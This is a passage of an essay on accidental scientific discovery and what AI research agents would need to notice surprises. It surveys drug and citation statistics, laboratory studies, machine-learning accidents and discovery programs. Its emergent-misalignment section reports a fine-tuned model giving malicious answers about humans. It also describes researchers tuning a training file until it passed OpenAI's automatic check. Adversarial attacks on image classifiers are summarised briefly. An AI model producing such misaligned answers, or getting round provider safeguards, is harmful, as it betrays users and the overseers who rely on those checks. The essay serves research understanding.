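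The experiment has weaknesses. Nahm and colleagues could establish the exact year of the change for only 49 libraries and assumed 1981 for the others, although the pattern held when they excluded the assumed dates. Since most libraries changed in the same year, anything else in the early 1980s that helped widely read scientists more than specialists could account for part of the gap. These scientists also encountered published articles, which an editor had already judged worth printing, whereas nobody has screened a strange instrument reading in this way.

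Even so, the average result should worry anyone who expects AI systems to make more accidental discoveries simply by running more experiments. The libraries gave everyone more encounters, but only some people's work became more innovative. Nahm and colleagues measured openness by whether scientists used other fields in their work. A base model has learned about more fields than any scientist has, but it may still draw on very little of that knowledge when it has a task to finish.

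### Drugs and highly cited papers

Approved drugs are convenient to count because each was valuable enough to reach patients and many have a recorded history. *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) reports a search of three books and one scientific paper for stories in which someone recognized the value of an accident. Of 1,437 drugs on the market, 84 (5.8%) had such a story, 31 involving incidents in the laboratory and 53 involving observations in patients. Dimenhydrinate, for example, was developed as an antihistamine and is now sold for travel sickness because of a chance observation by a trial participant.

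Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues then added 263 drugs that were chemically similar to the original 84 and treated the same conditions, which raised the total to 24.1% of all drugs. Of the added drugs, 21 were related to penicillin. Of the 88 anticancer drugs, 13 had accidental origins and 18 were derivatives, or 35.2% combined.

Counting derivatives makes sense for estimating how much of medicine descends from accidents. But the chemists who modified penicillin knew what they wanted, so their discoveries were directed, even though the discovery of penicillin was accidental. The 5.8% figure is therefore better for estimating how often accidents produce drugs, though it is still uncertain. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues think the true share is higher, because researchers don't report every accident. But it could also be lower, because one of their sources was a book called *Happy Accidents*,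 and people sometimes add an accident when retelling a deliberate discovery, as in the legend of Pasteur's holiday. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues also concede that many of their laboratory cases, and all of the clinical ones, were pseudoserendipity, like Goodyear's rubber. That label seems too strict for dimenhydrinate, since the people testing this antihistamine were not looking for a travel-sickness pill.

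The percentages are higher among the most important drugs. Kesselheim and Avorn (2013), in *The most transformative drugs of the past 25 years*, asked about 180 expert physicians to agree on which new drugs had changed their fields. *The roles of academia, rare diseases, and repurposing* (2015) traces the histories of 26 drugs and drug classes that physicians judged transformative. Nine (35%) began as products for another condition, and ten (38%) were developed for a rare disease before proving much more widely useful. Some of these changes of use may have begun with a surprise, as sildenafil's did, and others when someone deliberately tried an old drug on a new disease. The count doesn't separate the two.

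A study of a similar list of 28 drugs arrived at a figure more than twice as high. According to Harvard Gazette's *Most transformative meds originate in curiosity-driven science, evidence says* (2018), eight out of ten could be traced to one or more fundamental discoveries with no clear path to a medicine. On average, the discovery came 30 years before the drug's approval. This figure is higher because it counts drugs that the original biologists did not foresee, whereas the lower figure counts drugs first meant for something else. Those biologists may have found exactly what they were looking for about how cells work, in which case only the use of their discovery was unforeseen.

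For science more broadly, the usual source is a 1996 study by Juan Miguel Campanario. It drew on commentaries in the magazine *Current Contents*, which invited scientists to describe how their highly cited papers came about. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) report that Campanario read 205 of these commentaries and found that 17 (8.3%) mentioned chance or luck. When he checked the 17 original papers, only five explained the accident or gave enough hints to reconstruct it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that journal articles leave out most of the accidents behind them, so a language model trained on those articles would have few examples to learn from of a scientist following up an accident.

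*Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) lists Campanario's 8.3% alongside a 17% rate of serendipitous discovery from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers, and a figure of 33% that it attributes to Hargrave-Thomas. The Hargrave-Thomas drug paper itself gives 24.1% and 35.2%. These percentages do not estimate the same quantity, because the things counted range from commentaries that mention luck to drugs that resemble penicillin.

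### What each percentage counts

| What counts as unplanned | Share | Counted among | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded accident led to the drug | 5.8% | 1,437 marketed drugs | Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues |
| The author later mentioned chance or luck | 8.3% | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | Campanario, in McCay-Peet and Wells |
| The paper shares no merged category with its grant | 11% | 1.25 million grant-paper pairs | Aslan and colleagues |
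| Researchers put the discovery down to serendipity | 17% | Survey of over 3,000 researchers | Willems and colleagues, in Ross and colleagues |
| The benefit did not match the prediction | 24% | 209 pairs of British case study and grant | Yaqub and colleagues |
| An accident led to the drug or to a chemical relative | 24.1% | 1,437 marketed drugs | Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues |
| The drug was first developed for another condition | 35% | 26 transformative drugs and classes | *The roles of academia, rare diseases, and repurposing* |
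| The paper has at least one new merged category | 58% | 1.25 million grant-paper pairs | Aslan and colleagues |
| The original discovery had no clear path to a drug | About 80% | 28 transformative drugs | Harvard Gazette |

The three figures based on reported accidents range from about 6% to 17%. They come closest to measuring serendipity in the strict sense, but they also include accidents that solved the problem researchers were already working on, and they depend on people remembering and describing events accurately. The higher figures mostly count research with results outside its assigned category, drugs later found to have a second use, or basic science whose uses nobody could foresee. They therefore don't measure the share of science that depends on accidents.

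All nine percentages are also based on work that succeeded, at least to the point of publication, approval or a claimed benefit. Like the famous stories, they cannot be used to estimate the chance that a particular odd result will be worth the time spent on it.

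## What scientists do when a result surprises them

Counts of papers and drugs don't show how scientists decide whether to spend time on an odd result. Interviews with the scientists give more direct evidence of that decision, and recordings of them at work are more direct than interviews.

### The floppy-eared rabbits

The best-known interviews are in "The Case of the Floppy-Eared Rabbits", a 1958 paper by the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox. According to a book review printed in Garfield's *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science* (1992), the paper draws on extensive interviews with Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner, the two scientists in Copeland's example. Barber and Fox wanted to know why only Thomas explained how papain, an enzyme from papaya, made the rabbits' ears droop.

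Thomas was trying to understand rheumatic fever, and suspected that the body's own protein-cutting enzymes caused some of the damage. He could not get those enzymes in pure form, so he injected rabbits with papain instead, according to his former collaborator Weissmann (2004) in *Lewis Thomas*. The rabbits' ears curled at the tips within four hours, hung limp by 18 hours and stood up again after three or four days. This happened every time, and the rabbits seemed otherwise well.

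Thomas examined slices of the ears under a microscope for days and found nothing wrong. He also assumed that cartilage was a "quiet, inactive tissue", which made it seem an unlikely place to look for a dramatic change. According to Weissmann, he explained the effect only "a few years" later. The delay may have been longer, because Thomas started using papain at Johns Hopkins, which he left before 1951, and solved the puzzle in about 1955.

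By then Thomas was at New York University and his main research had stalled. Cortisone, a drug that reduces inflammation in patients, was provoking the reaction in rabbits that he had expected it to prevent. He showed the floppy ears to a class of medical students, and their questions led him to examine the tissue again. This time he compared slices from treated and untreated ears. The cells looked normal in both, but most of the material between the cells was gone from the treated ears. He had not noticed the loss before because he had no normal ear for comparison. Thomas told Barber and Fox that this oversight was the part of the story he was most ashamed of.

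Kellner was studying damage to heart muscle. He told Barber and Fox that he had looked for the cause of the drooping in muscle too, and had not thought of cartilage. Both men noticed the effect but started with an assumption that led them away from the answer. Thomas had a second chance because his other work was going badly and he had a class to teach. He justified the rabbit project on the grounds that it might explain how cortisone works, but admitted he had really done it because it was amusing. A researcher whose main project was going well would have had less reason to return to the ears.

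Two scientists are too few to show whether stalled projects usually help. Their recollections may also have been incomplete, although Barber and Fox published only two years after Thomas's paper on the ears. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded scientists at work and found that people forget surprisingly quickly how they reached a conclusion.

### Recordings of laboratory meetings

Dunbar's *How scientists think* reports on a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He found that the weekly laboratory meeting, where one scientist presents recent work and the others question it, gave a fuller record of how ideas developed than notebooks, papers or interviews did. He asked presenters beforehand what they thought their data meant and what they planned to do next, recorded the meeting, and then interviewed them again to see what had changed. Coders divided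 the transcripts into roughly sentence-length statements and grouped together those in which scientists reasoned about a particular finding.

Earlier experiments had given psychologists reason to expect that scientists would neglect surprises. In one well-known task, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they try to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. Most guess something like "numbers rising by two" and test only sequences that fit their guess. The rule is actually "any rising numbers", so every test succeeds and they never find their mistake. Baker's (1994) thesis *How Scientists Reason*, which Dunbar supervised, contrasts this research with work suggesting that good reasoners turn next to explaining an unexpected result. Kulkarni and Simon had built that rule into a computer program.

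Baker and Dunbar analysed four meetings of an immunology laboratory to see which description fitted real scientists. They classed a finding as unexpected if the scientist had predicted something else or expressed surprise. The six experiments presented had 70 conditions in total. Of the findings, 22 matched a prediction, 18 were unexpected and 30 came from exploratory work with no prediction. Surprises made up 26% of all the findings, and 45% of those where the scientist had made a prediction. Dunbar says they chose this laboratory because it had produced plenty of both expected and unexpected findings, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for science in general.

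The scientists gave surprises far more attention than expected results. Dunbar counted 176 interactions about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones, or roughly ten per surprise and one per expected result. Twelve of the 18 surprises led someone to propose a new hypothesis. This happened more often when the surprise contradicted the presenter's hypothesis (eight of ten) than when it fitted the hypothesis but was, for instance, much larger than predicted (four of eight).

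These figures measure how much attention surprises received, but Dunbar does not report how many of the twelve new hypotheses turned out to be right. The figures also cover only what people said in front of colleagues and the head of the laboratory, so they leave out any doubt a student kept private or strange reading a student decided was not worth presenting. Dunbar picked the four laboratories because their leaders were famous for innovative work, so ordinary laboratories may treat surprises differently. He had seen similar reasoning in biology laboratories at other universities and among doctors discussing patients, but the detailed counts come from one laboratory in one field.

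Even these scientists ignored some surprises. Dunbar distinguishes a field's core hypotheses from the auxiliary ones that a scientist adopts to get an experiment to work. The scientists pursued results that contradicted a core hypothesis at any stage of a project, but they ignored results that contradicted only an auxiliary one until later in the project. Ignoring these early on is a sensible way to save time, because a new experiment usually has many small things wrong with it.

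But an auxiliary assumption can hide a discovery. Yaqub recounts how Barry Marshall spent months failing to grow the spiral bacteria that his colleague Robin Warren had seen in samples from inflamed stomachs. Marshall thought they belonged to a group that grows within two days, so the laboratory threw out any plate that was still blank after 48 hours. Then some plates stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend, and the bacteria grew. The earlier failures came from a routine rule about when to discard a plate, not from anyone's theory of stomach disease.

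### From suspected fault to new explanation

Kuhn thought that scientists often blame the equipment when a result looks wrong, but Dunbar found that presenters made little attempt to explain their surprises away. Both could be right, because scientists have usually had time to check their equipment before they present a result to the whole laboratory. Dunbar's recordings would then contain mainly the surprises that remained after those checks. His chapter does not follow a surprise through every stage, but together with the case histories it suggests that scientists roughly start with the explanations that are easiest to check and then move on to harder ones.

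Scientists first suspect the method. Penzias and Wilson, for example, checked their antenna and removed the pigeons from it. This makes sense as a first step because a fault in the method is usually the most likely explanation and the easiest to test.

The next step is to repeat the experiment. Thomas had learned why this matters before he saw the rabbits' floppy ears. On Guam in 1945, he injected rabbits with a mixture of streptococci and heart tissue. They died within two weeks, with heart damage that looked like rheumatic fever, while rabbits given only one of the two ingredients stayed healthy. Thomas was sure he had solved the disease. Back in New York, he tried again with hundreds of rabbits, varying the doses in every way he could, but never saw the effect again. The Guam experiment had better controls than his first work on the ears, but its result was the one he couldn't reproduce.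 Controls show how two groups differ on one occasion, so scientists have to repeat even a well-controlled experiment to learn whether the difference will last.

A surprising result that can be repeated may still be a curiosity until someone connects it with another finding. Honor Fell, who directed a laboratory in Cambridge, had found that vitamin A stripped the material from between the cartilage cells of mouse bones growing in a dish. She and Thomas added papain to the bones and saw similar damage. Back in New York, Thomas and his colleagues gave rabbits large doses of vitamin A, and the rabbits' ears drooped within two days. The match suggested that vitamin A somehow releases an enzyme like papain from cartilage cells. Thomas could now relate the floppy ears to a process by which the body breaks down its own cartilage, though later research complicated the details.

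The last step is to form a new explanation, and Dunbar happened to record an example. A young researcher in the immunology laboratory was studying two diseases, one of the heart and one of the joints, each caused by its own type of immune cell. (Dunbar disguised their names to protect the laboratory's identity.) Everyone assumed that each type of cell travelled only to the organ it attacked, but the researcher found both types in both places and could not explain why.

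The head of the laboratory asked what the two types had in common that might let them enter the heart. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments and inferred that both carried the same chemical modification. Others built on this, but their first explanation did not fit all the results. They then proposed that entering an organ and starting a disease there depend on separate mechanisms, which everybody had been treating as one. Another member tested the idea against what they knew of the human disease and adjusted it. The whole room then realised what had happened and shouted with excitement.

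The experiment's design helped because each disease served as a comparison for the other. If only one type of cell had strayed, the group might have looked for something peculiar to that type. Since both had, it made more sense to ask what they shared.

Dunbar asked the researcher a week later, and again after one, three and nine months, how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the comparisons people had made during the meeting, or that several of them had contributed to the reasoning. If he had written a memoir, it would probably have described a flash of insight. This is another reason to distrust the famous stories, even those told honestly.

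### What colleagues contribute

In a talk Dunbar followed at a laboratory studying HIV, the presenter drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. Colleagues narrowed, broadened, replaced or rejected seven of those conclusions. Of the inferences Dunbar analysed in that laboratory, 30% combined premises from more than one person.

Experiments on brainstorming have often found that groups do no better than individuals. Dunbar thinks this is because the experiments put strangers together on arbitrary problems. Laboratory groups are different, in his view, because their members share goals and much of their knowledge, but each also knows some things the others don't.

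In the four laboratories' meetings, useful colleagues were usually other biologists who had worked on a different organism or run a different experiment, so the differences in background that mattered were fairly small. Scientists drew 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and all but two compared one biological case with another. For example, someone puzzled by a gene in the malaria parasite might ask what a similar gene does in clams. Scientists used the two analogies from outside biology to explain a point, not to form a hypothesis. More distant knowledge may help at some other stage, since Nahm and colleagues' library study found that scientists who read outside their field gained more from chance encounters.

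Yaqub warns that networks of colleagues may also discourage accidental discovery through groupthink. Warren struggled to interest specialists in his samples partly because they shared the belief that no bacteria lived in the stomach.

### Requirements for an AI research agent

To handle surprises as well as these scientists, an AI research agent would first need explicit expectations. Baker and Dunbar could class an exploratory finding as unexpected only if someone expressed surprise, because nobody had predicted any of the 30. An agent could avoid this problem by recording a prediction before each experiment. The prediction would have to include a size as well as a direction, or the agent would miss results that went in the predicted direction but were far too large. The agent would also need a normal case for comparison, as Thomas did.

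The agent would need well-founded trust in its own methods. Baker describes an experiment by Michael Gorman in which people tried to discover a hidden rule after being told that some of the feedback might be wrong. The feedback was all correct, but the warning made them less likely to find the rule, partly because they dismissed conflicting evidence as error and spent time rechecking. An agent that suspected every instrument would have the same trouble, but if it never suspected them, it would investigate every odd result caused by a fault. It would need to know how often each of its methods fails, and in what way. It would also need an accurate log of what it had done, including departures from the plan, so that it could trace an odd result back to an accident like Kelner and Dulbecco's plates by the window.

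An agent would need to keep unexplained results across experiments and over years, in a form that it can find again when a later result resembles them. Thomas was able to return to the ears long after he had failed to explain them because he remembered both the effect and how to produce it. The agent should also record the explanations it has tried and the assumptions behind them, since Thomas had to change his assumption that cartilage was inactive.

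Finally, a group of agents would need real disagreement. Its members would have to know different things, draw different conclusions from the same data and be able to overturn one another's conclusions, as the HIV researchers overturned most of their colleague's. They would also need a way to decide which objections justify another experiment. In the laboratories Dunbar watched, the senior scientist often made that decision, and could ask a sharper question when the first one got no answer.

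## Accidental discoveries within machine learning

The take-off argument concerns AI research before any other science, so accidents in machine learning matter most to it. These may differ from accidents in biology, because a machine-learning experiment is a computer program and cannot be contaminated by a mould spore. But researchers still forget to stop programs, ask questions unrelated to the experiment, and look at parts of a result they had no reason to check. Four well-known findings since 2011 came about in roughly these ways, and someone involved in each has described how it happened.

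### A run that nobody stopped

According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI trained small neural networks to find out how many example sums a network had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their networks memorised the examples and failed on new sums. Researchers usually stop a run when this problem, called overfitting, sets in, because more training normally makes performance on new examples worse.

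In a 2022 talk described in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), the team's leader, Alethea Power, said that the person training a neural network had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop it. After far more training than usual, the network suddenly became accurate on sums it had never seen, and automatic tests alerted the rest of the team. In MIT Technology Review's version, Burda and Edwards left several experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) presents the work as a planned study of how networks generalise, and its main text does not mention an accident, so anyone counting accidents from published papers would miss this one.

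The clearest example in Power and colleagues' paper is a network with about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed almost no ability on other examples until step 100,000 and took about a million steps to master them. The researchers had chosen settings that emphasised this delay. They also found that weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments.

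Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, later analysed a network that had "grokked" and found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added them using trigonometry. Nanda's explanation is that a network memorises first because that is easier to learn, but each memorised example takes up capacity. A general method needs less capacity, so a penalty on complexity gradually favours it, and accuracy jumps once the memorised answers have gone. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) shows that research on grokking continues. So far, grokking has mainly been used as a small, convenient example for studying how networks learn.

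Noticing grokking took no special insight, because the team's software was already measuring accuracy on unseen sums. The difficult part was training the model long enough for grokking to appear, which happened only because someone forgot to stop the run. An AI agent instructed to use its computing time efficiently would have stopped it. But an agent allowed to use a small share of that time on extremely long runs could have found grokking without such an accident.

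### The sentiment neuron

The next case involved a much smaller accident. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next character of a text would also learn to represent sentiment, meaning whether the text is favourable or hostile. They chose 82 million Amazon reviews as training text for this purpose, and training took a month on four graphics processors. A simple classifier they then built from the network's 4,096 internal units scored 91.8% on a standard sentiment test, above the previous record of 90.2%.

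OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes the researchers' surprise at finding that one unit in a neural network held almost all its information about sentiment. They had trained a classifier to detect sentiment from the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty for relying on many of them because this worked better when labelled examples were scarce. They noticed how few units the classifier used and looked more closely. On film reviews, the single unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. The researchers could also make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit's value.

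OpenAI concluded that training large networks to predict what comes next might be a good general way to learn useful representations. Companies now train language models this way, but the idea predates the discovery of the neuron. Radford and colleagues cite work from 2015 that had already used next-word prediction as preparation for other tasks, and they deliberately set out to take the idea further. They would have set their accuracy record even if they had never found the neuron, so an agent that looked only at accuracy would have matched the record and missed the neuron.

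### Adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, wanted to understand how a network recognises images. Chadha's *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), a set of notes on a Stanford lecture, describes how he took a picture of one object and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the network's score for a different object. The network changed its answer, but the picture looked the same to a person, when he might have expected it to start resembling the second object. This result at first seems like a bug. Goodfellow (2018) shows a famous example in which an invisible change to a picture of a school bus makes a network classify it as an ostrich.

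Szegedy told the data company Scale AI in an interview that he discovered these "adversarial examples" in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper, but he was "too lazy" to publish it. Then a colleague suggested a joint paper combining the finding with other odd properties of neural networks. Several contributors dropped out because their material was not interesting enough, so the paper was mostly about adversarial examples. The 2011 date depends on Szegedy's memory, and the earliest record Goodfellow has is an email from 2012.

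Szegedy noticed the anomaly immediately but almost didn't pursue it. An AI agent would not be lazy in the same way, but it would need a reason to write up a result nobody had asked for.

The delay probably did little harm, because other people were finding the same weakness on purpose. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when security researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. Goodfellow treats Biggio's discovery and Szegedy's as concurrent. As with the microwave background, the accident mainly affected who got the credit and how soon others took an interest. It got deep-learning researchers' attention, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are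 vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. They also reduced a network's errors on ordinary handwritten digits by adding adversarial examples to its training.

### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed account of an accident in machine learning is *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group. The group had been testing whether language models can describe their own tendencies. In one experiment, it planned to fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code, and then see whether the model could tell that it was doing so. The experiment had already failed once because OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file.

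In October 2024 the group submitted a paper on this subject. It was good enough to release, but they decided to strengthen it with more experiments, and Betley returned to the one that had failed. He removed examples that looked suspicious. He then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how suspicious each example would seem to a layman, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still letting them pass the check.

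Betley asked the fine-tuned model to rate how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. The experiment was about code, and Betley says he doesn't know why he asked. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe to see whether it really was misaligned. It refused, but when they asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly malicious answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), later tests found such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave them. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this. The group also described the experiment to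 people without revealing the outcome, and those people did not expect it.

Betley lists several points at which the group could have missed the effect. It is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a slightly stricter check by OpenAI would probably have hidden it. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and someone who asked a hundred times would have a chance above 99%. An AI agent could easily ask a hundred times, so it would not need this piece of luck. It would be less likely to ask about human values in the first place, since nothing in the task called for it. A laboratory could address this by asking every model it fine-tunes the same broad set of questions.

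Other groups soon extended the finding. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad advice, such as wrong medical information, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the effect in models trained by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and found that further fine-tuning could reverse it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions will draw misaligned answers afterwards.

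### Advances that researchers aimed at

All four accidents revealed something about how networks behave, but none directly gave researchers a way to build much more capable models. If AI agents had done the research and missed all four, capabilities might have advanced almost as fast, but people would have understood the models less well and had less warning of how fine-tuning can go wrong.

The advances that most improved capabilities look more deliberate. Eight researchers at Google created the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. One of them, Llion Jones, says in a talk quoted in *Lessons from Llion Jones* that they designed it to run as fast as possible on the hardware of the time. Luck did affect who took part. *Transformers: the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, a Financial Times article, reports that Noam Shazeer, frustrated with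 existing methods of generating language, heard colleagues discussing an idea called self-attention and offered to help. This was a chance meeting between people already looking for something better, so at most it resembles Goodyear's rubber.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power. Researchers obtain them through planned measurement, by training a series of models and fitting a curve to the results. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is even more explicitly directed, since developers choose mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can verify and reward the model for solving them. Either method can produce surprising results but can work without them.

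Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026) summarises a panel at which Jones called the transformer a feat of engineering and argued that the real breakthroughs will require research without a plan. This is a prediction, and the transformer, his best-known work, is evidence for planned research.

### Two innovations and most of the measured progress

A few examples on each side cannot show how much progress depended on each kind of discovery. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, come closer by measuring how much individual innovations contributed. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance took 1/22,000 of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time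 and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the combined gain from those they tested was less than tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading design before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budget typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient. Correcting an early scaling law, which had led developers to build models too large for the amount of data they used, contributed a further factor of 3.7. The other innovations contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains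 multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and the corrected scaling law together account for 88%.

Gundlach and colleagues do not discuss whether any innovation was an accident, but neither of the two largest, the transformer and the revised scaling law, appears to have been one. The transformer's designers wanted a better way to process language. A second group revised the scaling law after measuring the relationship again, and later work traced the original error to small models, uncounted parameters and a fixed training setting. On this evidence, at least 88% of the measured gain came from work aimed at roughly what it achieved.

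The percentage is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The two innovations did keep a majority share when the researchers varied the transformer's scaling advantage by 25% either way. The earlier estimate was 6.5 times the researchers' total, and the gap might reflect better data or many small improvements that they did not test. They also measured only the efficiency of initial training up to 2023, which leaves out reinforcement learning and anything that made models more useful without making training more efficient.

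Progress has also been concentrated in two dominant innovations, which makes it hard to predict the role of accidents. One large accidental discovery in the next decade would overturn the past pattern. The share of innovations that began as accidents would be a fair guide to the future if progress had come from hundreds of small ones.

### Easy to repeat, but sometimes only at great expense

Machine learning has some advantages over laboratory biology for catching accidents. Anyone with a single graphics processor can reproduce grokking, whereas nobody can recreate the exact conditions of Fleming's laboratory in the summer of 1928. Software can log every setting, so a researcher can trace an odd result to a forgotten run or a faulty line of code far more easily than Kelner and Dulbecco could trace theirs to a window. Researchers can also return to a saved model with new questions, so they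 could still have found the sentiment neuron if they had looked for it a year later.

A log contains only what someone decided to measure. Even a complete log of Betley's fine-tuning run could have contained nothing about enslaving humans, because that appeared only in the model's answers to his questions.

Some surprises also don't appear in small experiments. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4o, showed less emergent misalignment, and that the scaled-down GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that new methods whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in small tests, and that some might even make a small model worse. Millions of AI agents running small experiments could therefore discard a valuable method, and there would not be enough computing power for all of them to run large ones.

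The four accidents are good evidence that unplanned discoveries happen in machine learning, since the accounts come from the discoverers or their colleagues. Like the famous stories from other sciences, they give almost no evidence of how often such discoveries happen. Estimating that would require a count like the one Aslan and colleagues made for medical grants. The AI companies are well placed to make one, because they could have each of their agents record its aim and prediction before every run.

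## Programs built to follow surprises

Programs that set an expectation before each experiment date from the 1980s. They grew out of a theory of discovery by Herbert Simon, an American psychologist who helped found AI research. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon argued that great discoveries come from the same mental processes people use to solve any other problem. These are heuristic search, in which people use rules of thumb to avoid trying most of the possibilities, and recognition, in which people notice a cue because of what they already know.

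Simon cited an experiment in which 14 college students received the data behind Kepler's third law of planetary motion without being told what the numbers meant. Four found the law. A program called BACON had rediscovered a dozen or more important laws from similar starting points. Finding the formula may therefore not require genius, but someone had already picked out the relevant numbers for both the students and the program.

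Simon described a "surprise heuristic" that good scientists follow when they make accidental discoveries. They first find the scope of the surprising phenomenon, then look for its mechanism. When Michael Faraday found that a moving magnet produced an electric current, he worked out when this happened and then why. Simon took Pasteur's remark about prepared minds to mean that there is "no surprise without expectations, and no expectations without knowledge". He conceded that his theory came from studying first-rate scientists and that nobody had studied unsuccessful ones much. They may pursue surprises just as keenly, in which case the heuristic would not explain much about success.

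### KEKADA

Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe KEKADA, a program that puts the surprise heuristic into practice. They modelled it on the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1932 how the body makes urea. KEKADA stores each experiment as a list of substances, conditions (such as the acidity and the type of tissue) and expected results. It then works through a loop:

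1. Starting from a surprising result, it generates several hypotheses and picks one.
2. It proposes experiments to test that hypothesis and sets an expected range for each result.
3. The user types in what happened.
4. If the result is within the range, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis and carries on.
5. If the result is outside the range, the program drops what it was doing and returns to step 1 with the new surprise.

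For example, KEKADA might predict from earlier experiments that liver tissue given ornithine (an amino acid) and ammonia will produce urea at a rate between 2 and 10. If the rate is 20, the program abandons its previous goal and studies the excess urea. It never returns to the old goal on its own. Kulkarni and Simon found that this approach worked well on their test problems, though they admit that switching goals so easily sounds like a bad idea.

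The program has several strategies for studying a surprise. It can try to magnify the effect by changing the conditions, which makes later experiments easier to interpret. It can test the effect's scope by trying related substances, and it generalises when more than three of them behave the same way. It can remove ingredients one at a time to see which ones are necessary, check the separate stages of a process, or look for a link with another anomaly.

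In one run, Kulkarni and Simon started KEKADA with the surprising fact that kidney tissue produces ammonia from ornithine. The program failed to magnify the effect, but found that other amino acids also produced ammonia. As it collected data on more of them, glutamic acid yielded less of one product than expected, so KEKADA dropped the general study to investigate glutamic acid. Its hypothesis was that a side reaction was using up the missing product, and it proposed adding arsenite, which blocks some reactions. This should have left the ammonia unchanged, but the ammonia increased too. KEKADA switched goals again, tested whether something was consuming the ammonia, and found that glutamic acid combines with ammonia to form glutamine. Krebs had made the same discovery in 1933, when glutamine had no known role in metabolism.

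If the result had been new, it would have come close to Walpole's definition, since the run began with a question about ornithine. But people supplied every result, including the first surprise, and chose which substances and conditions the program could represent. If the tissue had changed colour, KEKADA could not have registered it unless someone had listed colour as a variable. Of its 43 rules, 28 applied to any science and 15 were specific to a field such as biochemistry. The test problems also came from history, so Kulkarni and Simon knew these surprises had been worth following. None of the strategies they describe includes checking whether an odd result comes from faulty equipment, which is usually the first thing scientists check.

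Kulkarni and Simon themselves concluded that KEKADA "would not be a good experimental scientist". They found that real scientists had additional rules of thumb, which did not help on the test problems but would help on many others. They thought a useful assistant would need far more knowledge of its field and better ways to combine numerical and qualitative reasoning. KEKADA's plans were also too abstract for anyone to carry out without filling in the details.

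### AutoDiscovery

Language models supply much of the knowledge that KEKADA lacked. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes and runs a program to test it, and analyses the output. Its reward depends on *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far a result moves a belief.

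To estimate the belief, the system asks a language model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, before showing it any results. It then asks *n* more times with the results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" *k*₀ times before and *k*₁ times after, the two beliefs are:

Before: Beta(1 + *k*₀, 1 + *n* − *k*₀)

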